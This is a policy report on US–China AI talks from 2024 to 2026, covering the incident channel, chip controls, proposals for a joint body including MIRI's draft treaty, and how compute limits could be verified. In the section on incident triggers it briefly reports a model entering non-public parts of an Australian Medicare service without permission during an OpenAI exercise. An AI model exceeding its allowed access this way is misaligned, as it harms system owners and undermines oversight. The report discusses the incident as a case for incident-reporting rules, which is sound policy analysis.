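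The gap in nuclear forces is a larger obstacle. China has several hundred warheads and the United States several thousand. Chinese officials have long argued that the countries with the largest arsenals should cut theirs first. In 2020 Fu Cong, the Chinese foreign ministry's arms control chief, said China would gladly join talks if the United States cut its arsenal to China's level. Chinese officials also argue that detailed transparency is more dangerous for the weaker side, because an enemy that knew the location of a small force could hope to destroy it in a first strike. China prefers to be open about its intentions, especially its promise never to use nuclear weapons first.

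The Soviet Union agreed to the INF Treaty even though it had many more missiles to give up than the United States, as the Federation of American Scientists' *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty Message* noted. But the treaty left both sides with none, and Beijing would find it much harder to accept a limit that left China permanently behind. The country in the lead on AI may also refuse monitoring if it believes its lead could become permanent, according to War on the Rocks.

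Supporters of an agreement can reply that the Soviet Union once objected to inspectors too. Graybeal told the senators that Moscow treated secrecy as a national asset and expected something in return for giving up any of it. The first SALT agreements went ahead without inspectors, and Soviet leaders accepted intrusive inspection in principle only in October 1986, according to the Federation of American Scientists. *Trust, but P(verify)*, by Panda and James McKeon (2026), argues that the main obstacles to nuclear verification have been political, though technology has also limited it. Political positions can change, as Moscow's did under Mikhail Gorbachev.

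The reply is persuasive that a joint commission could begin work years before either country admitted an inspector, but less persuasive about what the commission could limit. In about 1966, American planners shifted their attention from missiles to launchers because launchers were easier to count by satellite. The first agreements then applied limits to things each side could see. A similar AI agreement could cover the number and size of large data centres, but the two governments would still have to rely on each other's statements about what the chips inside were computing.

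## The US–China talks on AI, 2024 to 2026

American and Chinese officials held two formal rounds of talks on AI between May 2024 and mid-November 2026, the first in Geneva and the second in New York. Their presidents also agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and that each government should be able to warn the other of an AI incident. Neither the talks nor these agreements limit what either country can build. The public record consists mostly of separate statements by the two governments, and some claimed agreements appear in only one side's account.

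### Geneva, May 2024

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to the first talks when they met in California in November 2023. The talks took place in Geneva on May 14, 2024. Tarun Chhabra of the White House National Security Council and Seth Center, the State Department's acting envoy for emerging technology, led the American side. Yang Tao, head of the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese side. The Geneva meeting is the closest the two countries have come to AI talks led by their foreign ministries, although the officials who led it ranked far below minister.

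Afterwards the White House said the Americans had raised concerns about the misuse of AI, including by China. The Chinese foreign ministry said its side had objected to American restrictions on China's AI industry and called for the United Nations to be the main channel for global rules.

In *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, Singer (2026) argues that the talks failed because the Americans brought technical experts to discuss the most extreme risks in detail, while the Chinese brought foreign policy experts who wanted the United States to lift its export controls on chips. Singer works for an American think tank and runs unofficial talks between experts from the two countries. He probably overstates the contrast, because officials from China's science and industry ministries also attended. But the two governments gave different accounts of what was discussed,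 which supports his main point.

The United States and China held no second round of AI talks before Biden left office in January 2025. Neither government had much reason to hurry, because the Americans would not discuss lifting export controls and the Chinese had shown less interest in the risks of AI.

### One sentence on nuclear weapons

Biden and Xi met in Lima, Peru, on November 16, 2024, and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. They also said their countries should develop military AI prudently and responsibly. Each government included the statement on nuclear weapons in its account of the meeting, so neither can easily deny having accepted it.

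The statement covers the decision to use a weapon but not the systems that inform the decision. For example, an AI model could analyse radar data and warn a president of an incoming attack, and the president would still make the decision. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University in Beijing thinks a total ban on AI in nuclear command systems is unrealistic. He proposed that the two governments agree on red lines for those systems and extend the nuclear statement to Britain, France and Russia, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, a May 2026 newsletter article by aisafetychina.

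The newsletter credits the Geneva talks with producing the nuclear statement, but Singer says the talks made no meaningful progress. The two governments had other contacts in the six months between Geneva and Lima, so it is hard to tell how much Geneva contributed.

### The agreement in Beijing

The two governments held no further formal talks on AI risk until Trump's second term. Trump visited China from May 13 to 15, 2026. On May 19, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said the two presidents had constructive exchanges on AI and agreed to hold a dialogue between their governments, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). He gave no topics, dates or participants for the dialogue.

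Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the planned talks on "AI protocols" one of the visit's three most important achievements, and said they would aim to stop powerful models from spreading to non-state actors, such as criminal hackers. He expected the talks to start within four to eight weeks, according to aisafetychina, which noted that China had not confirmed this timetable. They began 18 weeks after the visit, on September 20.

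Chinese officials and scholars seemed to want a broader agenda than Bessent's. Before the visit, China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, said the two countries should "check brakes before setting off". Xiao Qian, also at Tsinghua, called a sweeping framework unrealistic and suggested narrow projects, such as exchanges on safety testing, joint exercises and a way to communicate about incidents. She warned that one country could mistake a malfunction in the other's AI system for a deliberate attack.

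Cai Cuihong of Fudan University in Shanghai argued that China would share testing methods and incident reports if the United States did the same, but would not accept risk assessments that Washington alone had designed. She also said that AI security should not become an excuse to restrict open-source models or cloud services. These scholars do not set policy, but Cai's last point anticipated a dispute that began six months later.

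### From New York to the September summit

By September 2026 the heads of American AI companies were asking the two governments to coordinate safety standards, and some wanted AI development to slow down. Neither government wanted a slowdown. Trump said one would help China catch up, and the Chinese foreign ministry warned against spreading panic, according to iFeng's *美财长：美方愿与中方讨论人工智能“共同风险”* (2026), a Chinese summary of an Axios report. Xinhua's *外交部：中美双方就AI问题保持着沟通* (邵 and 冯, 2026) reported that on September 7 the ministry had said only that the two sides were in contact about AI.

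Bessent told Axios he was willing to discuss shared risks and expected the talks to cover both open-weight and closed-weight models. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without the developer's supervision. This matters for incident reports because a developer keeps control of a closed-weight model and can switch it off, but cannot recall copies of an open-weight one. A senior American official said it made sense for Bessent to lead because he and Trade Representative Jamieson Greer were already in charge of relations with China.

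Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng met in New York on September 20. That evening Bessent told reporters that the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. Xinhua said only that the two men had discussed issues "relating to AI" (Sedensky 2026, *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks*).

Bessent soon said the two sides had agreed to open the proposed line for AI safety incidents, according to iFeng's *美财长：中美将在深圳继续讨论AI问题* (2026). China's commerce ministry did not mention the line when it described the New York talks on September 24, Global Times reported. The ministry called them the first dialogue on AI under the two countries' economic and trade consultations, which leaves out the Geneva talks.

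China confirmed the line after Trump and Xi's summit in Washington. Both governments published statements on September 26, and the parts on AI match closely:

| Subject | White House | Chinese foreign ministry |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | US–China Super Intelligence Dialogue | China–US AI dialogue |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | To exchange views on risks and benefits |
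| Warnings | A channel for AI incidents | A channel for AI-related incidents |
| Next meeting | By November | In November |
| Word for the technology | "Super intelligence" | "Artificial intelligence" |

*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) gives the American name and timetable for the dialogue. *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (Abiri, 2026), a commentary in the Chinese magazine Caixin, gives the Chinese name and the same two tasks. Neither version would oblige a government to report a particular incident.

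The White House also said the two leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", according to CBS News. Chinese officials have continued to say "artificial intelligence". Two days after the summit, for example, Guo Jiakun said China was willing to continue talks through the intergovernmental dialogue on AI.

Trump uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, whereas researchers normally use it for systems far more capable than people. The difference is harmless while the two sides are only exchanging views, but under a binding text, a government that wanted to avoid an obligation could argue that a promise about "super intelligence" did not yet cover any of its models.

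Guo called the dialogue an "important pathway" for developing AI to benefit people (The Express Tribune, *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI*, 2026). In the same statement, which Xinhua published in Japanese, he said the UN should have a central role in governing AI. China had taken a similar position in Geneva, so agreeing to two-way talks has not changed its preference for a global forum.

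Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, thought the summit's emphasis on contacts between working officials could make relations more stable, ABC News reported. Jeffrey Prescott, writing for the Carnegie Endowment, thought the two governments had chosen ceremony over action on AI safety. His criticism is a fair description of what they agreed, because the summit produced plans for a conversation and a warning line but no safety measure that either country had to carry out.

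The Chinese foreign ministry helped announce the dialogue but does not seem to run it. On October 8 a Bloomberg reporter asked its spokesperson, Mao Ning, when the first meeting would take place and whether senior officials would attend. Mao referred the question to the Chinese department responsible, according to Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？外交部回应*. A commission led by foreign ministers would therefore require Beijing to move the subject to the foreign ministry.

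### Chip controls and the rule of November 16

The Chinese delegation in Geneva wanted to discuss the American chip controls, which date from October 2022, but the controls were not on the agenda for AI in New York.

Singer supports keeping the two subjects apart. He thinks Washington should refuse any "chips for safety" deal, in which it would ease the controls in return for Chinese promises to make AI safer. In his view, both countries face the same dangers from misuse, so they have reason to work on testing without such a concession. He also believes China now takes extreme risks more seriously than it did in 2024, and cites the Shanghai AI Lab's tests for them.

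China agreed to a dialogue and an incident channel while the controls remained in force, which supports Singer's argument. But talks about warnings and testing methods require little of either side. Chips would be much harder to ignore in talks about a compute threshold, because the American controls already restrict how much compute China can buy. Chinese negotiators could reasonably ask why they should accept a second limit while the first applied only to them.

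China has also continued to bring up the controls in its trade talks, which Bessent and He Lifeng lead as well. In a video call on November 6, the Chinese side expressed serious concern about recent American economic restrictions. Xinhua's account of the call did not mention AI. Even if the agenda for the AI dialogue excludes chips, the officials who lead it have to deal with them in the trade talks.

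The dispute got worse ten days later, on November 16, when the US Commerce Department issued an interim rule that restricts remote access to advanced chips and servers. Chinese companies that could not import restricted chips had been able to rent time on them in data centres abroad, for example in Southeast Asia, and use them over the internet. The rule targets this practice. The administration also increased its scrutiny of chip exports to several countries.

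The new restrictions came after the spy scandal at Nvidia. Bessent had already criticised the Commerce Department for not blacklisting a company connected to the case. The Treasury and the National Security Council then directed and wrote the rule that Commerce issued, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*.

Bessent was therefore negotiating with China on AI while his department helped tighten the controls. Replacing him with Secretary of State Marco Rubio would not separate the two roles. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported that Rubio's department had also helped draft the new restrictions.

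Bessent argued that the competition and the safety talks did not conflict. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he said Chinese buyers could still get Nvidia's second-tier H200 chip with a licence, but had ordered few because China was trying to build its own chips. If he is right, Beijing may care less about the ban on buying American chips than about losing access to the better ones it had been renting.

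China's foreign and commerce ministries opposed the rule, and the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. Three days before the rule, Foreign Minister Wang Yi had called for more cooperation on AI and criticised the tendency to turn technology into a security issue. He was speaking to Americans at a Beijing dialogue between political parties, according to VOV's *Trung Quốc lại kêu gọi Mỹ tăng cường hợp tác AI* (2026).

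Even so, Xi went ahead with the Shenzhen summit and greeted Trump at the airport. The Straits Times cited Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at Natixis, who thought Beijing saw Trump as its best chance of stopping further controls. Beijing could also retaliate later, since its suspension of a ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was due to expire at the end of November, and the trade truce was due to end on January 10, 2027. The two presidents still discussed AI, but the rule gave China a new reason to make further cooperation conditional on chips.

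### What Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. Bessent and Rubio sat beside Trump. Xi called on the two countries to work together against AI's safety risks and always keep it under human control, according to Global Times (2026). The Chinese account also included a promise of more cooperation on AI. The United States had not published its own account when The Straits Times reported on the meeting.

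The next day Bessent gave CNBC a much more specific account, saying the presidents had agreed that humans should take part in any military decision made by AI and that AI should not carry out "major military actions" on its own. Later in the interview he said that no major military operation should start unless a human was involved.

The same attack could satisfy one of these descriptions and violate another. Suppose a commander approves an attack and software then chooses each target without asking anyone. This would satisfy the last description, because a human took part in starting the operation. But if choosing a target is a military decision, it would violate the first. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* pointed out that the Trump administration had not explained whether approval of a whole operation would be enough or a commander would have to confirm every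 strike.

Centrum.cz reported that the Chinese foreign ministry's account did not mention specific limits on military systems, and VOA found no written statement that included Bessent's version. Xi's general principle of human control is compatible with Bessent's claim but does not confirm it. Xi may well have accepted the idea in conversation, since he had agreed to a narrower version for nuclear weapons in 2024. The evidence for the nuclear commitment is stronger because it appeared in both governments' accounts.

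Neither government has explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that China's military wants AI to help it make decisions faster than its enemies. He warned that without clear limits, commanders under pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations. A human would then still give the order, but might not have time to judge whether it was right.

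Trump also said that both leaders wanted regulations on AI, Mint reported, citing Fox News. He did not identify any that they had accepted.

### The November round and the incident channel

Officials worked out the agenda and participants for the round due on November 27 through in-person and online discussions, according to 聯合新聞網, but no list of delegates was announced.

Bessent had left the timetable somewhat unclear. In September he said senior officials would meet again in Shenzhen in about two months to discuss AI. In a speech on November 10 he said the two sides would advance the dialogue there, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. But accounts of the Shenzhen summit describe a discussion between the presidents, not a separate round of the dialogue. Abiri's Caixin commentary, published on November 24, still described the next round as due that month. Abiri suggested that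 the two governments next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system.

The incident channel also seems to have been unfinished. Bessent said in the November 10 speech that the two countries were establishing it, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. He had announced an agreement to open the channel seven weeks earlier. Neither government has reported a test message or a real alert.

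The Board of Trade moved faster. Its agriculture group met within two months of the summit, A News reported. The group had a familiar subject and two trade ministries to run it, while the incident channel had no published rules on staffing or alerts.

The two governments could at least test the connection before they settle those rules. Operators on the Washington–Moscow hotline sent each other test messages every hour to check that the line worked.

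## Published designs for a joint AI body: mandate, chairs and legal form

Published designs for US–China cooperation on AI range from a communication line for warnings to an agreement that bans the largest training runs. The milder designs could build on the dialogue and incident channel that the two presidents endorsed in September 2026. The strictest would need new laws and far more political support than either government has shown. None of the designs puts the foreign ministers in charge, and a commission led by them would still depend on other agencies for people who can test AI models.

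### Warnings and red lines

The least demanding design sets no limits on AI. Erica Lonergan, writing in War on the Rocks, argues that governments should judge the dialogue and the channel as confidence-building measures, so neither side could be forced to report anything. She sees a benefit even when a rival stops cooperating, because a departure from agreed behaviour can serve as an early warning. She worries that officials may come to treat the negotiations as an end in themselves.

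She also notes that Washington and Moscow extended their Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers to cyber crises in 2013. The United States and China could likewise use an existing communication line for AI incidents, but that would help only if both sides answered it.

In September 2026, Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University proposed rules for military AI. Both took part in an unofficial dialogue that Brookings and Tsinghua University have run since 2019. According to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026), Sisson wants only humans to be able to start AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command systems or vital infrastructure. Jiang would forbid AI to attack nuclear command systems or use nuclear weapons autonomously, and would add protections for energy, finance and healthcare.

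Jiang also wants a shared definition of "meaningful human control", so that the two governments cannot use the term for different amounts of automation. Bessent's varying accounts of what Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen show why shared definitions matter.

His other proposal is a military hotline for AI incidents. If one country's defensive software responded automatically to suspicious activity and the other country mistook the response for an attack, the first government could use the hotline to say that the operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University doubts that such lines work with China, because Chinese officials will not talk until the top leaders have decided on a response, which may take days. Beijing would therefore have to authorise its duty officers in advance to send and answer a first message.

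Neither government has publicly endorsed these proposals. With red lines of this kind, each government usually decides for itself whether a breach has occurred and how to respond.

### A quarterly dialogue at cabinet level

Bill Bishop, who writes the China newsletter *Sinocism*, proposed a permanent Strategic AI Dialogue. He drafted the plan with an AI system called Astra and doubted that it was politically feasible.

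Bessent and He Lifeng would lead the dialogue and attend at least two of its four meetings a year. Each meeting would last two days and preferably take place in Switzerland. Specialists would examine particular risks, senior officials would negotiate proposals, and the principals would approve decisions. The State Department and the Chinese foreign ministry would manage the diplomacy without leading the talks.

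The agenda includes nuclear command, financial stability, job losses, AI-enabled crime and biological dangers such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of natural molecules). More than a dozen agencies on each side could take part, including China's military and its Ministry of State Security. Bishop argues that civilian regulators alone could not deal with the most serious risks. He would keep a small permanent core and bring in other officials as needed, which might avoid the 400-person delegations of the old Strategic and Economic Dialogue.

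He gives much of the technical work to OSTP, the White House science office, which would first have to satisfy the Wolf Amendment. The dialogue would not limit training. Its two principals could approve narrow understandings if both agreed, but there would be few firm obligations.

### Steps towards slowing development

The Center for American Progress, in *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), concentrated on loss of control, which means that people can no longer restrain an advanced AI system. The centre, a Washington think tank close to the Democratic Party, proposed five steps before the September talks:

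- a "red phone" for urgent AI safety concerns
- a shared definition of a "genuine security threat"
- a regular working group on slowing, or "pacing", frontier development
- open publication of research on AI alignment (making systems pursue the goals people intend) and on controlling models
- a joint statement by Trump and Xi

The phrase "genuine security threat" came from a post by China's state broadcaster, CCTV, which wanted to distinguish such threats from ordinary technological competition. CCTV also said that Washington should prove its rules bind American companies before asking China to restrict its own. The Center for American Progress thought the United States had largely met this demand. Washington had already restricted releases by Anthropic and OpenAI, while exempting Chinese open-weight models from its voluntary testing framework.

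The working group could include scientists, companies and safety organisations as well as officials. It would discuss how each country uses tests and restrictions. Washington would consult its allies before accepting any joint rules, so the group would start without the power to slow anything.

The only broken promise the centre considered was a failure to publish research. If the United States published its methods and China did not, Chinese developers could still use the American methods to make their own models safer, which would benefit Americans too. This is a good argument for sharing ways to make a model follow instructions, but a weaker one for sharing research that exposes gaps in a company's monitoring, because an attacker could use that research.

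Within weeks, the two governments agreed to an incident channel and another round of talks. They did not announce a definition of a threat or a promise to publish research. On September 8, Bessent had already rejected a pause, saying that China would not pause.

### The draft ban on superintelligence

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that studies the dangers of advanced AI, published the most demanding design. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains draft treaty articles with a commentary on each. The paper defines superintelligence as AI substantially smarter than humans at every mental task. Scher and colleagues think building it with current methods could cause human extinction, so they want governments to forbid it until researchers have solved the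 safety problems, which could take decades.

They would prefer to limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. The draft limits compute instead:

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | No report or approval needed |
| From 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Advance report, approval and monitoring |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Forbidden |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ FLOP | Forbidden |

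These limits are low. A training run on 10,000 chips for 100 days, at the speed assumed earlier, would use about 35 times the permitted maximum. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in 2024, took about three times the maximum. Developers could keep running existing models of that size but could not train new ones, unless the agreement's technical body allowed an exception for uses such as medical technology or self-driving vehicles.

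The draft would also require governments to register any cluster of AI chips with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Governments would have 120 days to find these clusters, move them into declared facilities and submit a list, which they would update at least every 90 days.

Scher and colleagues chose 16 chips because a cluster of that size would take too long to break the ban. At a realistic speed of about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations per second, it would reach 10²² FLOP in a week but need two years to reach 10²⁴.

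An Executive Council, made up at first of only the United States and China, would set policy by consensus. A Coalition Technical Body would do the daily work under a director-general, whom the council would appoint for four years. The technical body could:

- approve or refuse transfers of AI chips
- keep a list of permitted training methods
- order a pause in a training run that showed worrying abilities
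- require owners to switch off chips whose use it could not verify
- decide which AI research to monitor and which to prohibit

Each council member could veto the technical body's decisions.

A government that discovered a forbidden run would have to stop and report it. Any unauthorised development beyond the limits would count as an attempt to build superintelligence. The draft has a dispute procedure, but the response could escalate from diplomacy and sanctions to disrupting the project, for example by disabling its chips. Such a threat might deter a small country, but between two nuclear powers it could start the kind of crisis that a joint body is supposed to prevent.

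Scher and colleagues concede that the agreement would mean giving up America's lead in AI, forgoing useful technology and risking the exposure of secrets, and that the political will is missing. They therefore suggest reaching the full agreement in stages, beginning with confidence-building and transparency measures much like Lonergan's. Bessent's position in November 2026 was almost the opposite of MIRI's. AsiaOne reported that he called a continued American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

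### Who should chair it

A joint body needs both chairs who can commit their governments and specialists who understand the models. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that in each country these people work in different agencies, and calls this problem the "expertise-authority gap".

In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, knows the most about testing frontier models. Companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind voluntarily let it evaluate their systems, but it cannot require them to or stop a release. It is also politically weak. In April 2026 the White House forced out its new director after four days because he had worked at Anthropic, and in June officials reportedly told it to stop publishing evaluations temporarily.

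Other American expertise is in the security agencies. The National Nuclear Security Administration has tested Anthropic's models for nuclear risks in a Top Secret setting since April 2024. Many Chinese agencies share responsibility for AI policy, but none has clear authority to evaluate frontier risks, according to Asia Society.

Bessent and He Lifeng have authority and already run the talks, but Bessent has a small staff and the Treasury has done little work on AI. Keeping the two men in charge would avoid a new dispute about who leads, but it would tie AI safety to their trade negotiations.

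The best argument for having the foreign ministers lead the commission is that their ministries already handle arms control. AsiaOne reported that AI is a formal responsibility of the Chinese foreign ministry's arms control department. The State Department's Bureau of Arms Control, Deterrence and Stability covers emerging technology and would be its natural counterpart. Officials in both offices know how to negotiate definitions and commitments, which would matter more if the commission administered limits.

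Asia Society doubts that an arms control approach would suit rules on testing and releasing commercial models, because so much money is at stake. It also blames the end of the Geneva talks mainly on the choice of generalist diplomats and White House staff, who lacked technical knowledge and authority over frontier models. That probably gives too much weight to staffing, since the two governments also wanted to discuss different things and the American presidency changed hands eight months later. But the warning still applies to a commission under the foreign ministers, who would have the same shortage of specialists.

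Chairs from science agencies would be closer to the researchers, but those agencies have less power over other ministries. China's science ministry could not overrule the State Council's regulations on imported technology, and it would be no better able to restrict a military AI project. OSTP and the Chinese ministry are better suited to leading a working group.

If the two governments chose their foreign ministers as chairs, each could appoint a technical deputy with written authority to speak for the agencies that test models. CAISI would be the obvious source of an American deputy. But Asia Society notes that CAISI also publishes politically sensitive assessments of Chinese models, so Beijing might not see its staff as neutral experts.

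The deputies would also need a first subject. Asia Society suggests starting with the misuse of AI to make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons, because neither government wants those abilities to spread. Cyberattacks would be harder to discuss, since each country would suspect the other of looking for weaknesses.

### What should trigger a warning

The incident channel has no public definition of an incident. According to EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that the two countries also lack a shared understanding of how to respond to a notice, so one could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

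The same report describes a June 2026 incident in which a model entered non-public parts of an Australian Medicare statistics service during an internal exercise at OpenAI. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. A rule that required reporting only serious damage would not oblige the United States to tell China about this incident, but a rule covering any AI system that enters a network without permission would, even though the incident did not involve China.

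A narrower rule could require notice when an AI system enters a network in the other country without permission, or interferes with military or nuclear systems, whether or not it has done damage. Reporting other incidents could remain voluntary. This would cover the cases most likely to look like an attack without overloading the channel with reports of minor failures.

Officials might prefer to report any model that shows dangerous abilities on a test, but they would need a test that both governments could see. Under an executive order of June 2026, the United States uses a classified benchmark to decide which models need a national security review, according to Asia Society. Writing that benchmark into a joint text would reveal it to China.

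Jiang's three descriptions (accidental, unauthorised or under investigation) would be enough for the first message, which should not have to explain the cause. A fuller report could follow. Each government would also have to make its AI companies report incidents quickly so that it could warn the other.

### Treaty, executive agreement or political promise

A political promise is the easiest form to agree on. Biden and Xi did not need legislative approval to affirm human control of nuclear weapons in 2024. But a later leader can drop such a promise just as easily, and it creates no legal duty to send a notice or attend a meeting.

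An executive agreement is binding under international law, but the president can conclude it without the Senate's consent. The 1979 science agreement takes this form, which would suit a commission that handled warnings and exchanged testing methods.

A US commitment to limit AI may also need legislative approval. Section 2573 of Title 22 of the US Code bars the government from committing the United States to limit its armed forces or armaments "in a militarily significant manner" except by treaty or with authority from a new act of Congress. A treaty needs the support of two-thirds of the senators present. The other route needs only ordinary legislation, such as the joint resolution by which Congress approved the SALT Interim Agreement in 1972.

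The law was not written with AI training in mind. A duty to report incidents would not limit weapons, so it should fall outside the law. A cap on commercial training runs would restrict companies, but opponents could argue that it would also limit the armed forces, which depend on those companies' models. A cap on the Pentagon's training would be much harder to defend without Congress. Congress would probably have to act in any case, because the president would need legal power to enforce the cap on private developers. Scher and colleagues cite the 1998 law that applied the Chemical Weapons Convention to American companies.

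In China, the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress ratifies treaties and important agreements, and it would be unlikely to reject one that Xi supported. Rejection is more likely in Washington, so negotiators might start with an executive agreement on warnings and tests, and leave limits for a later text.

A treaty would not guarantee that the limits lasted. Trump took the United States out of the INF Treaty in 2019 without a Senate vote.

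### Consensus and automatic duties

The MIRI draft requires both governments to agree, so each could block inspections of its own sites and training runs in the other country. The council must unanimously approve any challenge inspection, which is a short-notice visit to a suspected site. Inspectors from both countries must also approve any training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. A Chinese inspector could therefore stop an American medical company from training a permitted model, and Washington could retaliate by blocking a Chinese company's run.

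Automatic duties avoid some of these disputes because they do not depend on a new decision each time. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, for example, the duty to update the chip register is automatic. A commission could also make incident notices, annual meetings and visits automatic, with fixed deadlines. A government could still refuse to comply, but it could not claim that the commission had never reached a decision.

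Deciding who may change a compute threshold is harder. According to research that Scher and colleagues cite, better methods have cut the compute needed to reach a given level of ability by about two-thirds each year. If that continued for three years, a developer could get the performance that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today from about 4 × 10²² FLOP, and the same threshold would prevent much less. The draft therefore also restricts research into better training methods, but winning support for that restriction would be very hard in either country.

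The draft lets the director-general change a threshold immediately if waiting would create a security risk. The change expires after 30 days unless the council approves it. The text does not make clear whether a member could use its general veto during those 30 days. Negotiators would have to settle this, because the emergency power would add little if either government could cancel a change immediately.

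Foreign ministers could instead keep control of the main limit and let specialists revise the technical rules, such as how to count operations on a new kind of chip. A revision could take effect unless both governments rejected it. The two governments would probably not accept this method for the limit itself, because each would give up its veto over one of its most important industries.

The specialists would need a small permanent secretariat to keep records, maintain the English and Chinese versions of documents, and prepare proposals. It could start with staff lent by both governments. A body as powerful as the one MIRI proposed would make sense only after the governments had agreed on limits for it to administer.

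### Whether other countries should join

A US–China commission could handle warnings between the two governments, but a ban that covered only those two countries would eventually fail. Scher and colleagues estimate that developers elsewhere would probably catch up with the current frontier within a couple of years, so they want other countries to join and would deny AI chips to those that refused. The council could add members, but the draft keeps it small so that fewer governments have to agree to each change.

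Taiwan is a special problem because its company TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, but Beijing regards Taiwan as part of China and would not let it sign as a state. The draft suggests copying an arrangement for nuclear safeguards, under which Taiwan accepts international inspectors without belonging to the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

Bishop would begin with the two governments and later offer successful rules to other countries. This order seems the most practical for a commission led by foreign ministers. The ministers' embassies could keep allies informed from the start, and other countries could adopt the same incident notices without getting a vote on the channel between Washington and Beijing.

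## Checking a limit on AI training: monitoring and inspection

The United States and China could check a high limit on AI training largely with existing methods, such as chip registers, satellite images and visits to data centres. A low limit would be much harder to check, because a forbidden run could fit in an ordinary-looking building. Under either limit, the hardest task is finding chips that a government has hidden, which inspectors cannot do if they visit only declared sites.

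An agreement could require only that developers declare any training run above a compute threshold and accept monitoring of it. This would be much milder than MIRI's draft because it would ban nothing, but a commission would need most of the same evidence to administer it.

### The size of a run at two thresholds

Suppose the threshold is 10²⁶ FLOP and each chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. A single chip would take 2.5 × 10¹¹ seconds to reach the threshold, so a developer finishing in 100 days (8.64 million seconds) would need about 29,000 chips. If each chip draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and other equipment, the site needs about 40 megawatts (MW), roughly what 30,000 American homes use.

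At 10²⁴ FLOP, the ceiling in MIRI's draft, the same calculation gives about 290 chips and 0.4 MW. A developer willing to wait a year would need only about 80 chips.

Proposals for international agreements differ by even more than this. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight, four of which cap training runs at levels ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. The European Union already uses a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP to identify models that may pose systemic risks. But Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, points out that European regulators have no independent technical way to check the figures developers report.

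A commission might also have to lower its threshold as training methods improve. At the rate cited in MIRI's draft, a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today would take 10²⁴ in a little over four years. A limit that is fairly easy to check at first could therefore become very hard to check.

### Counting chips and declaring sites

Monitoring starts with each government listing the AI chips on its territory, with their serial numbers, owners and locations. New chips are easier to track than existing ones because so few companies can make them. TSMC makes almost all the most advanced processors, three companies make the high-speed memory they need, and only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the most advanced chip-printing machines. These companies could report each chip as it left the factory, and the commission could follow it to a data centre. China would also have to report what its own chip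 factories produced, and these reports matter more as it relies less on foreign suppliers.

Nobody has a full list of the chips already in use. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates from Epoch AI, a research institute, of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Epoch could trace 15.7 million of them to the companies that own them, and attributed another 1.1 million to China without identifying the owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect further work to still leave around a million chips unaccounted for, enough for more than 30 simultaneous training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP.

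Small errors in the register matter much more at the low threshold. Suppose a country has a million chips and its register misses 1 percent of them. Those 10,000 chips would need about 290 days to reach 10²⁶ FLOP but only three days to reach 10²⁴.

Each government then declares its data centres and the chip count, power supply and operator of each. Before a large run starts, the developer also declares which chips it will use, for how long, and how much compute the run will take. A United Nations brief, *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), warns that self-reporting does not replace outside checks. Declarations are still useful because inspectors can compare them with the evidence. A false declaration would break the agreement even if inspectors never found out what the chips had been doing.

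The rule must define what counts as one run. A developer could train a model with 0.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP, stop, and later use another 0.2 × 10²⁶ to improve it under a new name. Neither run would cross the threshold, although training the finished model would have taken 1.1 × 10²⁶ in total. The declaration should therefore include the compute used to train any earlier model the developer builds on.

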